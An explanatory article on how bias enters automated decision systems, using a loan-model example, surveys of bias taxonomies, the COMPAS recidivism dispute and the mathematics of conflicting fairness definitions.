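# Algorithmic discrimination: how hidden bias enters automated decisions

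## What algorithmic discrimination is and where surveys say it comes from

Algorithmic discrimination is the unjustified unequal treatment of a group, such as women or an ethnic minority, by a computer system that scores, ranks or selects individuals. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to sift job applications, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems use machine learning. Programmers supply past cases instead of writing the decision rules themselves, and software finds the statistical patterns that link facts about each person to what happened later.

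Algorithmic discrimination seldom comes from a rule that someone wrote. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas, a researcher on computing, and Andrew Selbst, a lawyer, described it as "almost always an unintentional emergent property of the algorithm's use", which makes its source hard to find and to explain to a court. An employer could also use a model to hide deliberate discrimination, which they call masking. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), given to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes unintentional discrimination as more pressing because it is probably far more common and easier to overlook.

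### How a lender's model turns past loans into a decision

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) uses a loan-approval system as its running example. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers. Each record contains inputs, called features, such as income, occupation and debt history, and shows whether the borrower defaulted. Default is the target variable, the outcome the lender wants to predict, and the value recorded for each borrower ("defaulted" or "repaid") is that borrower's label.

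The developers might use 600 of the records for training, during which the software adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions are as close as possible, on average, to the 600 labels. They try several versions, compare them on another 100 records and keep the best. They then test that version on the last 300 records, which they did not use to train or choose it.

For each new applicant, the model estimates the chance of default as a score between 0 and 1. Somebody at the lender then has to choose a cut-off. Using the same model, the lender refuses an applicant who scores 0.18 if the cut-off is 0.15, but approves that person if it is 0.20. Any cut-off produces two kinds of error. The lender refuses some people who would have repaid and approves others who default. The false positive rate is the share of refusals among people who would have repaid. Applicants care most about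 wrongful refusals and lenders about bad loans, so choosing which error to report favors the concerns of one group over the other.

### What the law forbids, and what "bias" means

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, as when a lender marks down women because they are women. Disparate impact, which is harder to see, occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms one protected group more than another without sufficient justification. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example of a lender that looks at postcodes. Even if nobody enters race into the model, a postcode carries much of the same information where neighbourhoods are segregated. An input,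 or combination of inputs, from which a protected attribute can be inferred is called a proxy. Because of proxies, a lender cannot keep information about race out of its model just by deleting the race column.

The phrase "without sufficient justification" means that unequal outcomes alone do not establish discrimination. Barocas and Selbst explain that a disparate impact claim in US employment law has three stages. The worker first shows that a practice falls harder on a protected group. The employer then answers that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business, and the worker may reply that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The second stage cannot be decided from numbers alone. Mehrabi and colleagues describe a widely used dataset in which men earn more than women, and women work fewer hours on average. Some researchers call the part of the pay gap that matches the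 difference in hours "explainable" discrimination and treat it as legitimate. But working hours may themselves reflect who looks after the children. A lender that relies on income faces the same question of whether the disparity is justified, which has to be answered on moral or legal grounds.

The word "bias" causes more confusion than any of these legal terms. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, trace it back to a slant, such as the lopsided weight that makes a bowling ball curve. The statistician Ronald Fisher used it for the distance between an estimate and the true value. Machine learning researchers use it for the assumptions that let a model generalise, since a learner without them would have to treat every possible future as equally likely. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum introduced the moral sense in *Bias in Computer Systems*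 (1996). They call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, which excludes random glitches and consistent errors that treat nobody unfairly.

Bias in the statistical sense and bias in the moral sense can each occur without the other. If the lender's model overstates everyone's chance of default by three percentage points, it is biased in Fisher's sense, but the lender can correct this by moving the cut-off, and no group is worse off than another. A model that predicts default perfectly can still be unfair if one group defaults more often because earlier lenders, employers and governments kept it poor.

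### Where bias enters, from the loan records to the refusal

Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted biases by origin. Pre-existing bias is present in society, or in the designers' own attitudes, before the system exists; technical bias comes from limits and choices in the design; emergent bias appears only after people start using the system. Twenty years later, Barocas and Selbst followed the steps of building a model, from defining the target variable through the training data and the choice of features to proxies, and treated masking separately. Suresh and Guttag added testing and use to these steps and named seven sources of harm across the process. Mehrabi and colleagues collected 23 types of bias from earlier work and placed them on a loop that runs from data to algorithm to user and back to data. All four schemes describe the same process, and nearly everything in them occurs in the lender's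 project.

**Choosing what to predict.** The lender wants "good customers", which is too vague for a computer to predict. The phrase could mean people who never miss a payment, people who eventually repay, or people who earn the lender money. A borrower who often pays late and owes a fee each time is not a good customer by the first definition, but may be by the other two. Barocas and Selbst likewise argue that reasonable people will disagree about what makes a "good" employee, and that each definition can have a larger or smaller impact on protected groups. The data cannot settle which definition to use, because somebody has to pick one before the software can look for patterns. Friedman and Nissenbaum list the attempt to "formalize the nonformal" among the causes of technical bias.

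**Recording what happened.** Default data depend on how people record defaults. Suppose the lender's collectors report late payers within a week in some districts and after two months in others. The files will then show more defaults in the strict districts for the same behaviour. Suresh and Guttag call this measurement bias and describe three ways it arises. The recorded quantity, which they call a "proxy" in a different sense from the legal one, may oversimplify the concept it represents, as when a university reduces "successful student" to a grade average. The method may vary between groups, as when a company watches one factory more closely and so counts more mistakes there. Or the accuracy may vary, as when doctors miss a disease more often in some groups of patients. Label bias occurs when labels systematically misstate the true outcome for one group. Labels that record human decisions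 are especially prone to it. For example, a model trained on past loan officers' approvals learns to imitate the officers, including their prejudices.

Adding more data does not fix biased labels, as Suresh and Guttag illustrate with two hypothetical cases. In the first, a model for detecting heart attacks misses too many in women. It improves when its developer adds records of more women, because it had too few examples. In the second, a developer trains a model to rate job candidates using scores assigned by people, and the model gives women lower ratings. Adding more women changes nothing, because their scores have the same bias.

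Historical bias can remain even when every label is right. Families whom banks turned away for generations have less savings, so they default sooner after losing a job. Their group therefore has a higher base rate, the share of people for whom the predicted outcome occurs. The model's predictions are accurate, but they help keep the group at a disadvantage. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), an earlier version of Suresh and Guttag's framework, uses image search as the example. In 2018, women led 5 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Google changed its image results for "CEO" to show a higher share of women than that. Whether that was right depends on what one thinks a search engine is for, not on any error in the data.

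**Deciding whose records to use.** The lender knows only whether the people it lent to repaid, so its training data leave out everyone its officers refused. If it gathers further data through a smartphone app, it will miss many older and poorer people. Underrepresentation, which Suresh and Guttag call representation bias, means the data contain too few members of some group for the model to work well on them. It also arises when a lender trains a model on data from one city and uses it in another. ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, is an example. About 45 per cent of its pictures came from the United States, 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India, and a model trained on it did markedly worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from India or Pakistan.

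A perfectly fair sample does not remove the problem, as Suresh and Guttag point out, and a little arithmetic shows the reason. Let a group make up 5 per cent of borrowers and exactly 5 per cent of the training data. Training minimises the average error, which is

average error = 0.95 × (error in the majority) + 0.05 × (error in the minority).

If a minority makes up 5% of the training data, a change to the model that cuts the majority's error by one percentage point and raises the minority's by ten lowers the average error by 0.45 points (0.95 minus 0.5). Training therefore favours the change, even though nobody intended to disadvantage the minority and the sample was correct.

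**Choosing the inputs.** A lender can collect only some details about an applicant, and those details may describe some groups better than others. Barocas and Selbst call this the problem of granularity. Their example is an employer who relies on the reputation of an applicant's university and so overlooks capable people from groups that seldom attend famous universities. A lender that relies on credit-card history similarly overlooks creditworthy people who have always paid in cash. More detailed information often exists, but it costs money, and the lender may decide that greater accuracy for a minority isn't worth it.

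Proxies raise the opposite difficulty, because they can make a model more accurate. Evolv, a company that predicted which workers would soon quit, found that distance between home and workplace was one of its best predictors. Because housing in the United States is racially segregated, distance could also be a proxy for race, so Evolv left it out. Other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst divide discriminatory models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". The inaccurate ones are easier to address under the law. For accurate models, they find no obvious way to decide how closely an input must track race to be a concern, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it.

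Bias can enter when a model is fitted, because one formula for everybody can be wrong for some groups. An income that jumps from month to month may signal trouble for an office worker and nothing unusual for a farmer, so a model that learns a single rule will misjudge one of them. This is called aggregation bias, and it can occur even when the groups are equally represented in the data. Mehrabi and colleagues give the example of HbA1c, a blood marker doctors use to monitor diabetes, whose levels differ in complicated ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from farming, where advice that suits the irrigated plains of Punjab is wrong for rain-fed Vidarbha, another region of India. Combining groups can also mislead people who are looking for discrimination. In a dispute over graduate admissions at Berkeley, women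 had a lower overall admission rate because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Within individual departments, they did about as well as men or slightly better.

Developers' modelling choices can also widen gaps in performance, which Suresh and Guttag call learning bias. Engineers often shrink a model so that it needs less computing power, but the smaller model tends to lose what it learned about rare cases while keeping what it learned about common ones. Training methods that protect the privacy of individuals in the data have a similar effect because they limit how much any unusual record can influence the model.

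Testing can fail to reveal bias. Of the 300 test records, 15 come from the 5 per cent group. If the model gets 6 of those 15 wrong, its overall accuracy falls by only two percentage points, and a manager who sees only that figure will not notice. Suresh and Guttag use "evaluation bias" for test data that do not represent the people on whom the model will be used, and say a poor choice of measure makes it worse. Breaking the results down by group helps with this problem but not with label bias, because the test records come from the same files as the training records. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains, standard validation checks whether a model predicts the recorded quantity, and a model can do that very well even when the recorded quantity is the wrong one.

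Deployment bias is a mismatch between the problem a model was meant to solve and the way people use it. A loan officer may treat a score as final though the developers meant it as advice (automation bias), or the lender may sell its default scores to landlords. Friedman and Nissenbaum's category of emergent bias includes many of the same cases. The law article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* repeats their example of a flight-booking system that ranks journeys with a single airline above journeys that change carrier. This ranking does no systematic harm among national airlines, but it puts foreign airlines at a disadvantage when they are added to the system, because they need partners to reach most domestic airports.

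The lender's decisions then shape the data from which its next model learns, which is called a feedback loop. An applicant it refuses never gets the chance to repay, so no record will ever show that the refusal was a mistake, and the next model is trained without that information. Mehrabi and colleagues drew their scheme as a circle because a bias that starts with users can later appear in the data.

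The four vocabularies line up roughly like this:

| Step | Friedman and Nissenbaum | Barocas and Selbst | Suresh and Guttag | Mehrabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to predict | technical | target variable | measurement | measurement |
| Recording outcomes | pre-existing | training data | historical, measurement | historical, measurement |
| Deciding whose records to use | pre-existing or technical | training data | representation | representation, population, sampling, self-selection |
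| Choosing inputs | technical | features, proxies | measurement | measurement, omitted variable |
| Fitting the model | technical | no separate term | aggregation, learning | aggregation, algorithmic |
| Testing | no separate term | no separate term | evaluation | evaluation |
| Use | emergent | no separate term | deployment | emergent, user interaction, popularity |

### Why nobody notices: three kinds of opacity

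An applicant who is refused sees none of these steps. Opacity means that outsiders, users or makers cannot see why a system decides as it does. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in a 2016 article, *How the Machine "Thinks"*.

The simplest form of opacity is secrecy. A lender keeps its target variable, inputs and threshold private to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming the system. A court order or a disclosure law can reveal the choices people made about them. But even if the lender published its code, most applicants, loan officers and judges would lack the expertise to read it. They would not understand, for instance, that what the files record as a "default" depends on how fast the collectors report it.

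A large model may combine thousands of inputs through millions of numbers that mean nothing individually, so even its developers may be unable to tell which combination of harmless-looking inputs is acting as a proxy for race. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) connects this with accountability, since people, regulators and sometimes the developers themselves cannot contest an output they cannot understand.

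An audit tests a system for unequal treatment or outcomes. Whichever of the three is the cause, an auditor can compare refusal rates between groups without examining the model. But the auditor needs the decisions and each applicant's group membership, and the lender may refuse to share the decisions and may never have recorded the groups. A finding of unequal refusal rates also does not show which step caused them, and so what to repair.

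### Objections to the lists

The categories overlap. Suresh and Guttag write that theirs are not mutually exclusive, and Mehrabi and colleagues call theirs intertwined. *Bias by Design* (2025), a study of health-care systems, compared several such schemes and found broad agreement on the stages (data, model development, use) but not on the names or the level of detail. "Demographic bias" in one scheme is part of "representation bias" in another, and "institutional bias" combines historical and aggregation bias. Besides historical and measurement bias, the longest list includes faults of research in general, such as funding bias, where researchers please their sponsors, and mistaking a correlation for a cause. These faults can mislead a lender about a loyalty programme, for example, without discriminating against anyone.

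Overlap matters more when authors don't define their terms. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on bias in language software and compared the harm each paper gave as its motive with what it measured. They distinguished allocational harms, where a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities such as loans and jobs, from representational harms, where it demeans a group or ignores its existence. Thirty papers named allocational harms as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Most of the others measured something easier, such as whether a model associates certain names with unpleasant words, and assumed that this would lead to harm to job applicants. About a sixth of the papers gave a vague motive or none.

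Criticism from Blodgett and colleagues changed little. Ghosh and Wilson examined 189 papers from four leading groups of conferences and found no working definition of bias in 155 of them. Of those 155, 94 appeared in the five years after the criticism. Ghosh and Wilson count a paper that offers only a mathematical measure as having no definition, though some researchers would say that a precise measure is a definition. Their count of subjects is less open to dispute. Gender appears in 80 per cent of the papers, race or ethnicity in 30 per cent, age in 21 per cent and religion in 19 per cent. Only 20 papers explain how to use the findings in a working system.

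Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, used software to sort the abstracts of 6,520 articles by topic. Three of the 18 topics they found concerned social and ethical bias. The other 15 concerned data, algorithms or particular applications, and some authors treated bias as a setting to be tuned. The spread is partly due to the method, since the team searched for the word "bias", which statisticians often use in senses unrelated to discrimination. The mix of meanings is still an obstacle for a lender's engineer who looks up "bias reduction" and finds methods for a different problem.

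*A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that the literature regularly confuses two moral meanings of bias, uneven accuracy between groups and decisions that depend on a protected attribute. It sorts 415 papers by which of the two they deal with. The lender's model could have either fault without the other. It might ignore race but be less accurate for one race, or use race and be equally accurate for all.

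The most important practical objection to a list of bias sources is that it doesn't show how much each source matters. A lender who reads all 23 entries learns what could be wrong but not where to look first. To rank the sources, researchers have to add one fault at a time to otherwise identical data and compare the damage. Suresh and Guttag at least tie each source to the part of the process that a repair would have to change, which rules out some useless repairs, such as collecting more records with the same bad labels. They deliberately leave out a table of remedies because they fear readers would take it for a complete set of solutions.

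### What the surveys of 2025 and 2026 change

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* provides a table of nine sources of bias, arranged around a loop, with a control for each. For aggregation bias, for example, the control is to use separate models for separate subgroups. Seven of the sources come from Suresh and Guttag, and the paper adds automation bias and feedback bias. These two additions shift the focus from training data to what people do with a system once they have it. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* reduces the sources to two, data and design, and suggests that a lack of diversity among designers is one cause of bias in design.

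Language models make it harder to trace bias through the pipeline than any new category of bias does. When a lender trains its own small model, the surveys can at least point to each step where a fault might enter. But a lender might now give an application letter to a general-purpose model and ask whether the writer seems reliable, without defining a target variable, collecting labels or training anything. Another company trained the model, first on an enormous amount of text and then in post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant that follows instructions and norms. The lender can test only the last steps, and a fault in the earlier ones also reaches every other business that uses the model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of these general-purpose models, acknowledges that the source and impact of their biases are poorly understood.

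Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, cite a count of at least 74 classifications of AI risks and object that almost all of them only list risks. Their own scheme, built at the auditing company Eticas, separates each risk from the mechanisms through which it appears and ties tests to those mechanisms, so that two auditors who check the same thing can compare results. The only example they publish in full concerns leaks of personal data. GPT-4-0314, an older OpenAI model, revealed email addresses in 0 per cent of trials when asked directly, 51 per cent after seeing one example of a leak and 84 per cent after seeing three, differences that an average would have hidden. For bias and fairness, Eticas publishes the names and definitions of established risks but not the thresholds its auditors use to grade a system.

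## COMPAS: measures of fairness that cannot all be met

COMPAS is software that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to break the law again. The name stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, and the company that developed it, Northpointe, now trades as Equivant. The software uses 137 items of information from criminal records and the defendant's answers to a questionnaire. It scores the risk of any new offence from 1 to 10, and gives separate scores for violence and for failing to appear in court. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The questionnaire does not ask about race.

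American courts consult scores of this kind when they set bail, pass sentence or decide on parole. Statutes in Pennsylvania and Virginia permit their use at sentencing, as Chouldechova notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Broward County in Florida mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial. Defendants there could not find out how the software calculated their scores, because Northpointe kept the formula secret. It told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, only that the formula included factors such as education and employment.

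### What ProPublica found in Broward County

In 2016 ProPublica tested whether COMPAS made the same mistakes about Black and white defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and looked them up in court records by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, just under 4 per cent of the matches were wrong. They counted a person as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and missed court dates.

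To compare errors, the reporters used 7,214 people and read a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. These are their counts for the two largest groups:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
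| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a medium or high score, which is a false positive rate of 45 per cent. For white defendants the rate was 23 per cent (349 of 1,488). A false negative is the opposite error, a low score for someone whom the police later arrest. The false negative rate was 28 per cent for Black defendants with a new arrest and 48 per cent for white ones. The disparity in false positives remained when ProPublica counted only "high" scores as predictions of reoffending, with rates of 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white ones.

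Differences in age and criminal record explain part of this gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times higher for Black defendants than for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times higher.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered that the same prediction was roughly as reliable for Black defendants as for white defendants. Of the 2,174 Black defendants with a medium or high score, 1,369 (63 per cent) had a new arrest, compared with 505 of 854 white defendants (59 per cent). Other critics of ProPublica showed that defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates whatever their race.

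Both sides calculated correctly, and ProPublica had published the 63 and 59 per cent itself. They divided the same counts by different totals. ProPublica calculated what share of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged by COMPAS, while Northpointe calculated what share of the people COMPAS flagged did not reoffend. A defendant who doesn't intend to reoffend has more reason to care about ProPublica's number, but a judge interpreting a defendant's score needs Northpointe's.

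Northpointe's defence works less well for sex than for race. Among people with high scores, 61 per cent of the men reoffended within two years, but only 48 per cent of the women. A judge who read a woman's score as if it were a man's would have overestimated her risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Seven definitions of fairness

Researchers have turned these competing intuitions into formulas. In these formulas, Y = 1 means that a person reoffends, and Ŷ = 1 means that the system flags the person. S is the score, and G is the person's group, a or b. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) is the share of group a that the system flags.

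**Demographic parity**, or statistical parity, requires the system to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

COMPAS gave a medium or high score to 59 per cent of Black defendants and 35 per cent of white ones. Demographic parity, which would require these shares to be equal, takes no account of what people go on to do. Chouldechova considers it suitable for hiring or university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

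**Equal opportunity** requires the same true positive rate, the share the system flags among people for whom the outcome does occur:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

This rule makes most sense when Ŷ = 1 is something people want, such as a loan. People who would repay then have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. A COMPAS flag is a burden, so the corresponding protection for defendants who would not reoffend is an equal false positive rate across groups.

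**Equalised odds** requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

ProPublica's complaint was that COMPAS fails this test.

**Predictive parity** requires the same positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who really reoffend:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b)

COMPAS comes close, with 63 and 59 per cent. Some papers, including *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), use the name for a stricter rule that also requires equal reoffending rates among people the system does not flag. COMPAS does a little worse on that requirement, as 35 per cent of Black defendants with a low score were arrested again, compared with 29 per cent of white defendants.

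**Calibration** applies the same idea to every score separately:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b), for every score s

A stronger version of calibration requires the score to equal the probability of reoffending, so that 30 per cent of people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If one group's flagged members mostly score 9 or 10 and the other's mostly score 5 or 6, a larger share of the first group's flagged members will reoffend.

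**Individual fairness** compares people instead of groups. Similar people should get similar scores:

|S(x) − S(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

Here x and x′ describe two people, and d measures how different they are in ways that matter for the decision. Choosing d is difficult because someone has to decide whether two defendants are alike if one has more prior arrests but lives where the police make more arrests.

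**Counterfactual fairness** asks whether the system would have made the same decision about a person who had belonged to the other group:

P(Ŷ(G←a) = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(Ŷ(G←b) = 1 | X = x, G = a)

The arrow means "had the person's group been", and X = x is everything the system knows about the person. Along with the entry for race, the test has to change whatever race may have affected, such as where the defendant grew up and how often the police stopped him. It therefore needs a theory of what causes what, which the data alone cannot establish. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine learning fairness notions*, nevertheless rate definitions based on causes as the most reliable for claims of disparate treatment.

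### Why the measures conflict

It would be convenient if a careful developer could satisfy all the group measures together. A short derivation rules this out for most cases. Take a group of N people with base rate p, the share who reoffend. The system misses a share FNR (the false negative rate) of the pN people who reoffend, so it correctly flags

pN × (1 − FNR).

A share PPV of all flags is correct, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate (FPR):

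FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova published this identity during the dispute about COMPAS. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, because the false positive rate then depends only on the base rate.

Suppose a score has a positive predictive value of 60 per cent and a false negative rate of 40 per cent in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people reoffend. The score correctly flags 300 of them, and since those make up 60 per cent of its flags, it flags 500 people in total. The other 200 flagged people are among the 500 who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40 per cent. In group B, only 300 people reoffend. The score correctly flags 180 of them and flags 300 people in total. The other 120 flagged people are among the 700 who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is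 about 17 per cent.

In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If COMPAS's overall PPV (61 per cent) and FNR (37 per cent) had applied to both groups, the identity would give false positive rates of 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants. The actual rates were 45 and 23 per cent. Given how inaccurate COMPAS is, the difference in base rates therefore accounts for about three quarters of the gap ProPublica found.

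Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS could give Black defendants the same PPV and false positive rate as white defendants only by missing about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffend. A court could instead give up predictive parity and use a different cut-off for each race. Suppose this produced a false positive rate of 35 per cent and an FNR of 38 per cent for both groups. Then 65 per cent of flagged Black defendants would reoffend but only 53 per cent of flagged white ones, and white defendants could complain that the court detained them on weaker evidence. Separate cut-offs are also disparate treatment, which American courts regard with suspicion when a government does it.

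Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that needs no cut-off. They ask for calibration in the stronger sense, and for two kinds of balance: people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not. Call these averages y and x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

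p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and therefore x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

If x and y are the same in two groups with different values of p, this can only hold when y = 1 and x = 0, meaning that everyone who reoffends scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The theorem thus has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. It does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's private estimates as much as to software.

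*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines a related conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds. The share of a group that a system flags is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. Equalised odds requires TPR and FPR to be the same in both groups, so if the base rates differ, the flagged shares also differ unless TPR = FPR. In that case the system flags reoffenders at the same rate as everyone else, which makes it useless for predicting reoffending.

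### Do unequal error rates show discrimination?

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues for giving up equal error rates among the conflicting measures, because they mislead when risk is distributed differently in the two groups. Suppose a score gives everyone's risk of reoffending exactly, and there are only two levels, 20 and 60 per cent. The court detains everyone at 60 per cent. Group A has 500 people at each level, and group B has 200 at the higher level and 800 at the lower. Of the 600 people in A who would not reoffend, the court detains 200, or 33 per cent. In B it detains 80 of 720, or 11 per cent. The false positive rates differ by a factor of three, although the court has treated people with the same risk alike. To equalise the rates, it would have to release some people in A with a 60 per cent risk or detain some in B with a 20 per cent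 risk.

A false positive rate averages over everybody in the group, including people whose risk is nowhere near the cut-off, while discrimination by a decision-maker would show at the cut-off. This problem is known as infra-marginality. The rate can also improve without making anyone better off. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) repeats the example of police who arrest more innocent people, whom the score then correctly rates as low risk. If they arrest 400 such people from group A, the group's false positive rate falls from 33 to 20 per cent.

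Corbett-Davies and Goel propose that the court estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes if they improve accuracy, and apply one cut-off to everyone. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex tends to overstate women's risk. Wisconsin is among the places that use sex-specific tools for this reason.

Their argument does not make the unequal burden disappear. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which people with a high score receive the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is then

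(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates).

She applied sentencing ranges modelled on Pennsylvania's guidelines to the Broward defendants. Black defendants received longer hypothetical sentences than white defendants, both among those with a new arrest and among those without. The exception was the most serious class of offence, where there were few cases.

Calibration does not guarantee fairness either, as Corbett-Davies and Goel stress. A bank that wants to avoid lending to a minority can score applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignore their incomes and credit histories. If minority and other applicants from the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can use them to turn away creditworthy people in poor areas. So Northpointe's evidence shows that COMPAS scores correspond to similar reoffending rates for both races, but not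 that the company used the information that would have separated low-risk Black defendants from high-risk ones.

### Rearrest is not reoffending

The single cut-off is only as fair as the risk estimates, which depend on arrests. No one in this dispute observed who committed a crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which the police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes, so some of the "false positives" probably reoffended without being caught. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, the labels and every measure that uses them are biased.

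Suppose half of each group reoffends, but the police arrest 80 per cent of the offenders in one group and 60 per cent in the other. The recorded base rates are then 40 and 30 per cent. Policing created this difference, which makes the fairness measures conflict, and a score calibrated to rearrest would overstate the first group's risk relative to the second's. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Black and white Americans who commit the same offence do face different arrest rates, particularly for minor drug crimes. Using a score trained on arrests may also send more police to the places where they already make most arrests.

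The usual remedy is to predict arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less affected by this bias. ProPublica's figures for the violence score suggest that this change would not end the dispute. The false positive rates were 38 per cent for Black defendants and 18 per cent for white defendants. The PPVs were again close, at 21 and 17 per cent. They were also very low, since about four in five of the people COMPAS flagged for violence had no arrest for a violent crime in the following two years.

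ProPublica also made a mistake in preparing its data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the dates when defendants received their scores. The court records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped these people if they had not been rearrested but kept 998 who had. Removing those 998 lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45 to 36 per cent.

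The correction leaves ProPublica's main finding intact. The false positive rate stays the same because it is calculated only from people with no new arrest, and Barenstein removed none of them. The false negative rate barely changes. The PPV, the measure Northpointe relied on, falls substantially because the extra rearrests had made COMPAS's warnings look more reliable than they were. The mistake also affected later research, since many teams had used the file without checking it. The base rates of 51 and 39 per cent come from the same file.

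### Does the conflict matter if small gaps are acceptable?

The theorems concern exact equality, which few practitioners demand. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that near-equality on all their conditions still requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but "nearly" can still allow sizeable differences. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) measured how much it allows by having a computer count the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV, in whole percentage points, that two groups could have. Across all pairs of base rates, 3,640 combinations satisfied exact equality. When they allowed gaps of up to 10 points, the number rose to 199,314. With gaps of 5 points, many combinations remained even where the base rates were up to 20 points apart.

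Bell and colleagues then looked for real examples in five datasets, including Ukrainian exam results and Taiwanese loans. In 29 of 32 pairings of a prediction task with an attribute such as sex or race, they could select a group of people that nearly satisfied all three measures. This evidence is limited because the program used the known outcomes to make the selections. It showed that suitable selections exist, but not that a model could find them in advance, which Bell and colleagues acknowledge is the open question. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, offer a partial answer with a method that adjusts a trained model's decisions to bring demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity as close together as possible. They report little loss of performance. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) concludes that impossibility results often overstate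 the conflict in practice.

How much this tolerance helps depends on how accurate the score is and how many people it flags. In the worked example, the false positive rates were 40 per cent for group A and 17 per cent for group B. If we let group B's PPV and FNR each be 5 points lower than group A's, its false positive rate rises only to 23 per cent. If the PPV is 90 per cent in both groups, however, the rates are 7 and 3 per cent, and most people would accept the difference. The same rates result if the PPV stays at 60 per cent but the system flags so few people that it misses 90 per cent of those who reoffend. Tolerance therefore helps most when the predictor is accurate or the programme has few places. It helps less with COMPAS, which flagged nearly half of all defendants and was wrong about two in five of those it flagged.

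Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, calculated the least unfairness that a gap in base rates forces on a system. For yes-or-no decisions, their result is

(gap in flagged shares) + (larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR) ≥ (gap in base rates) × (TPR − FPR).

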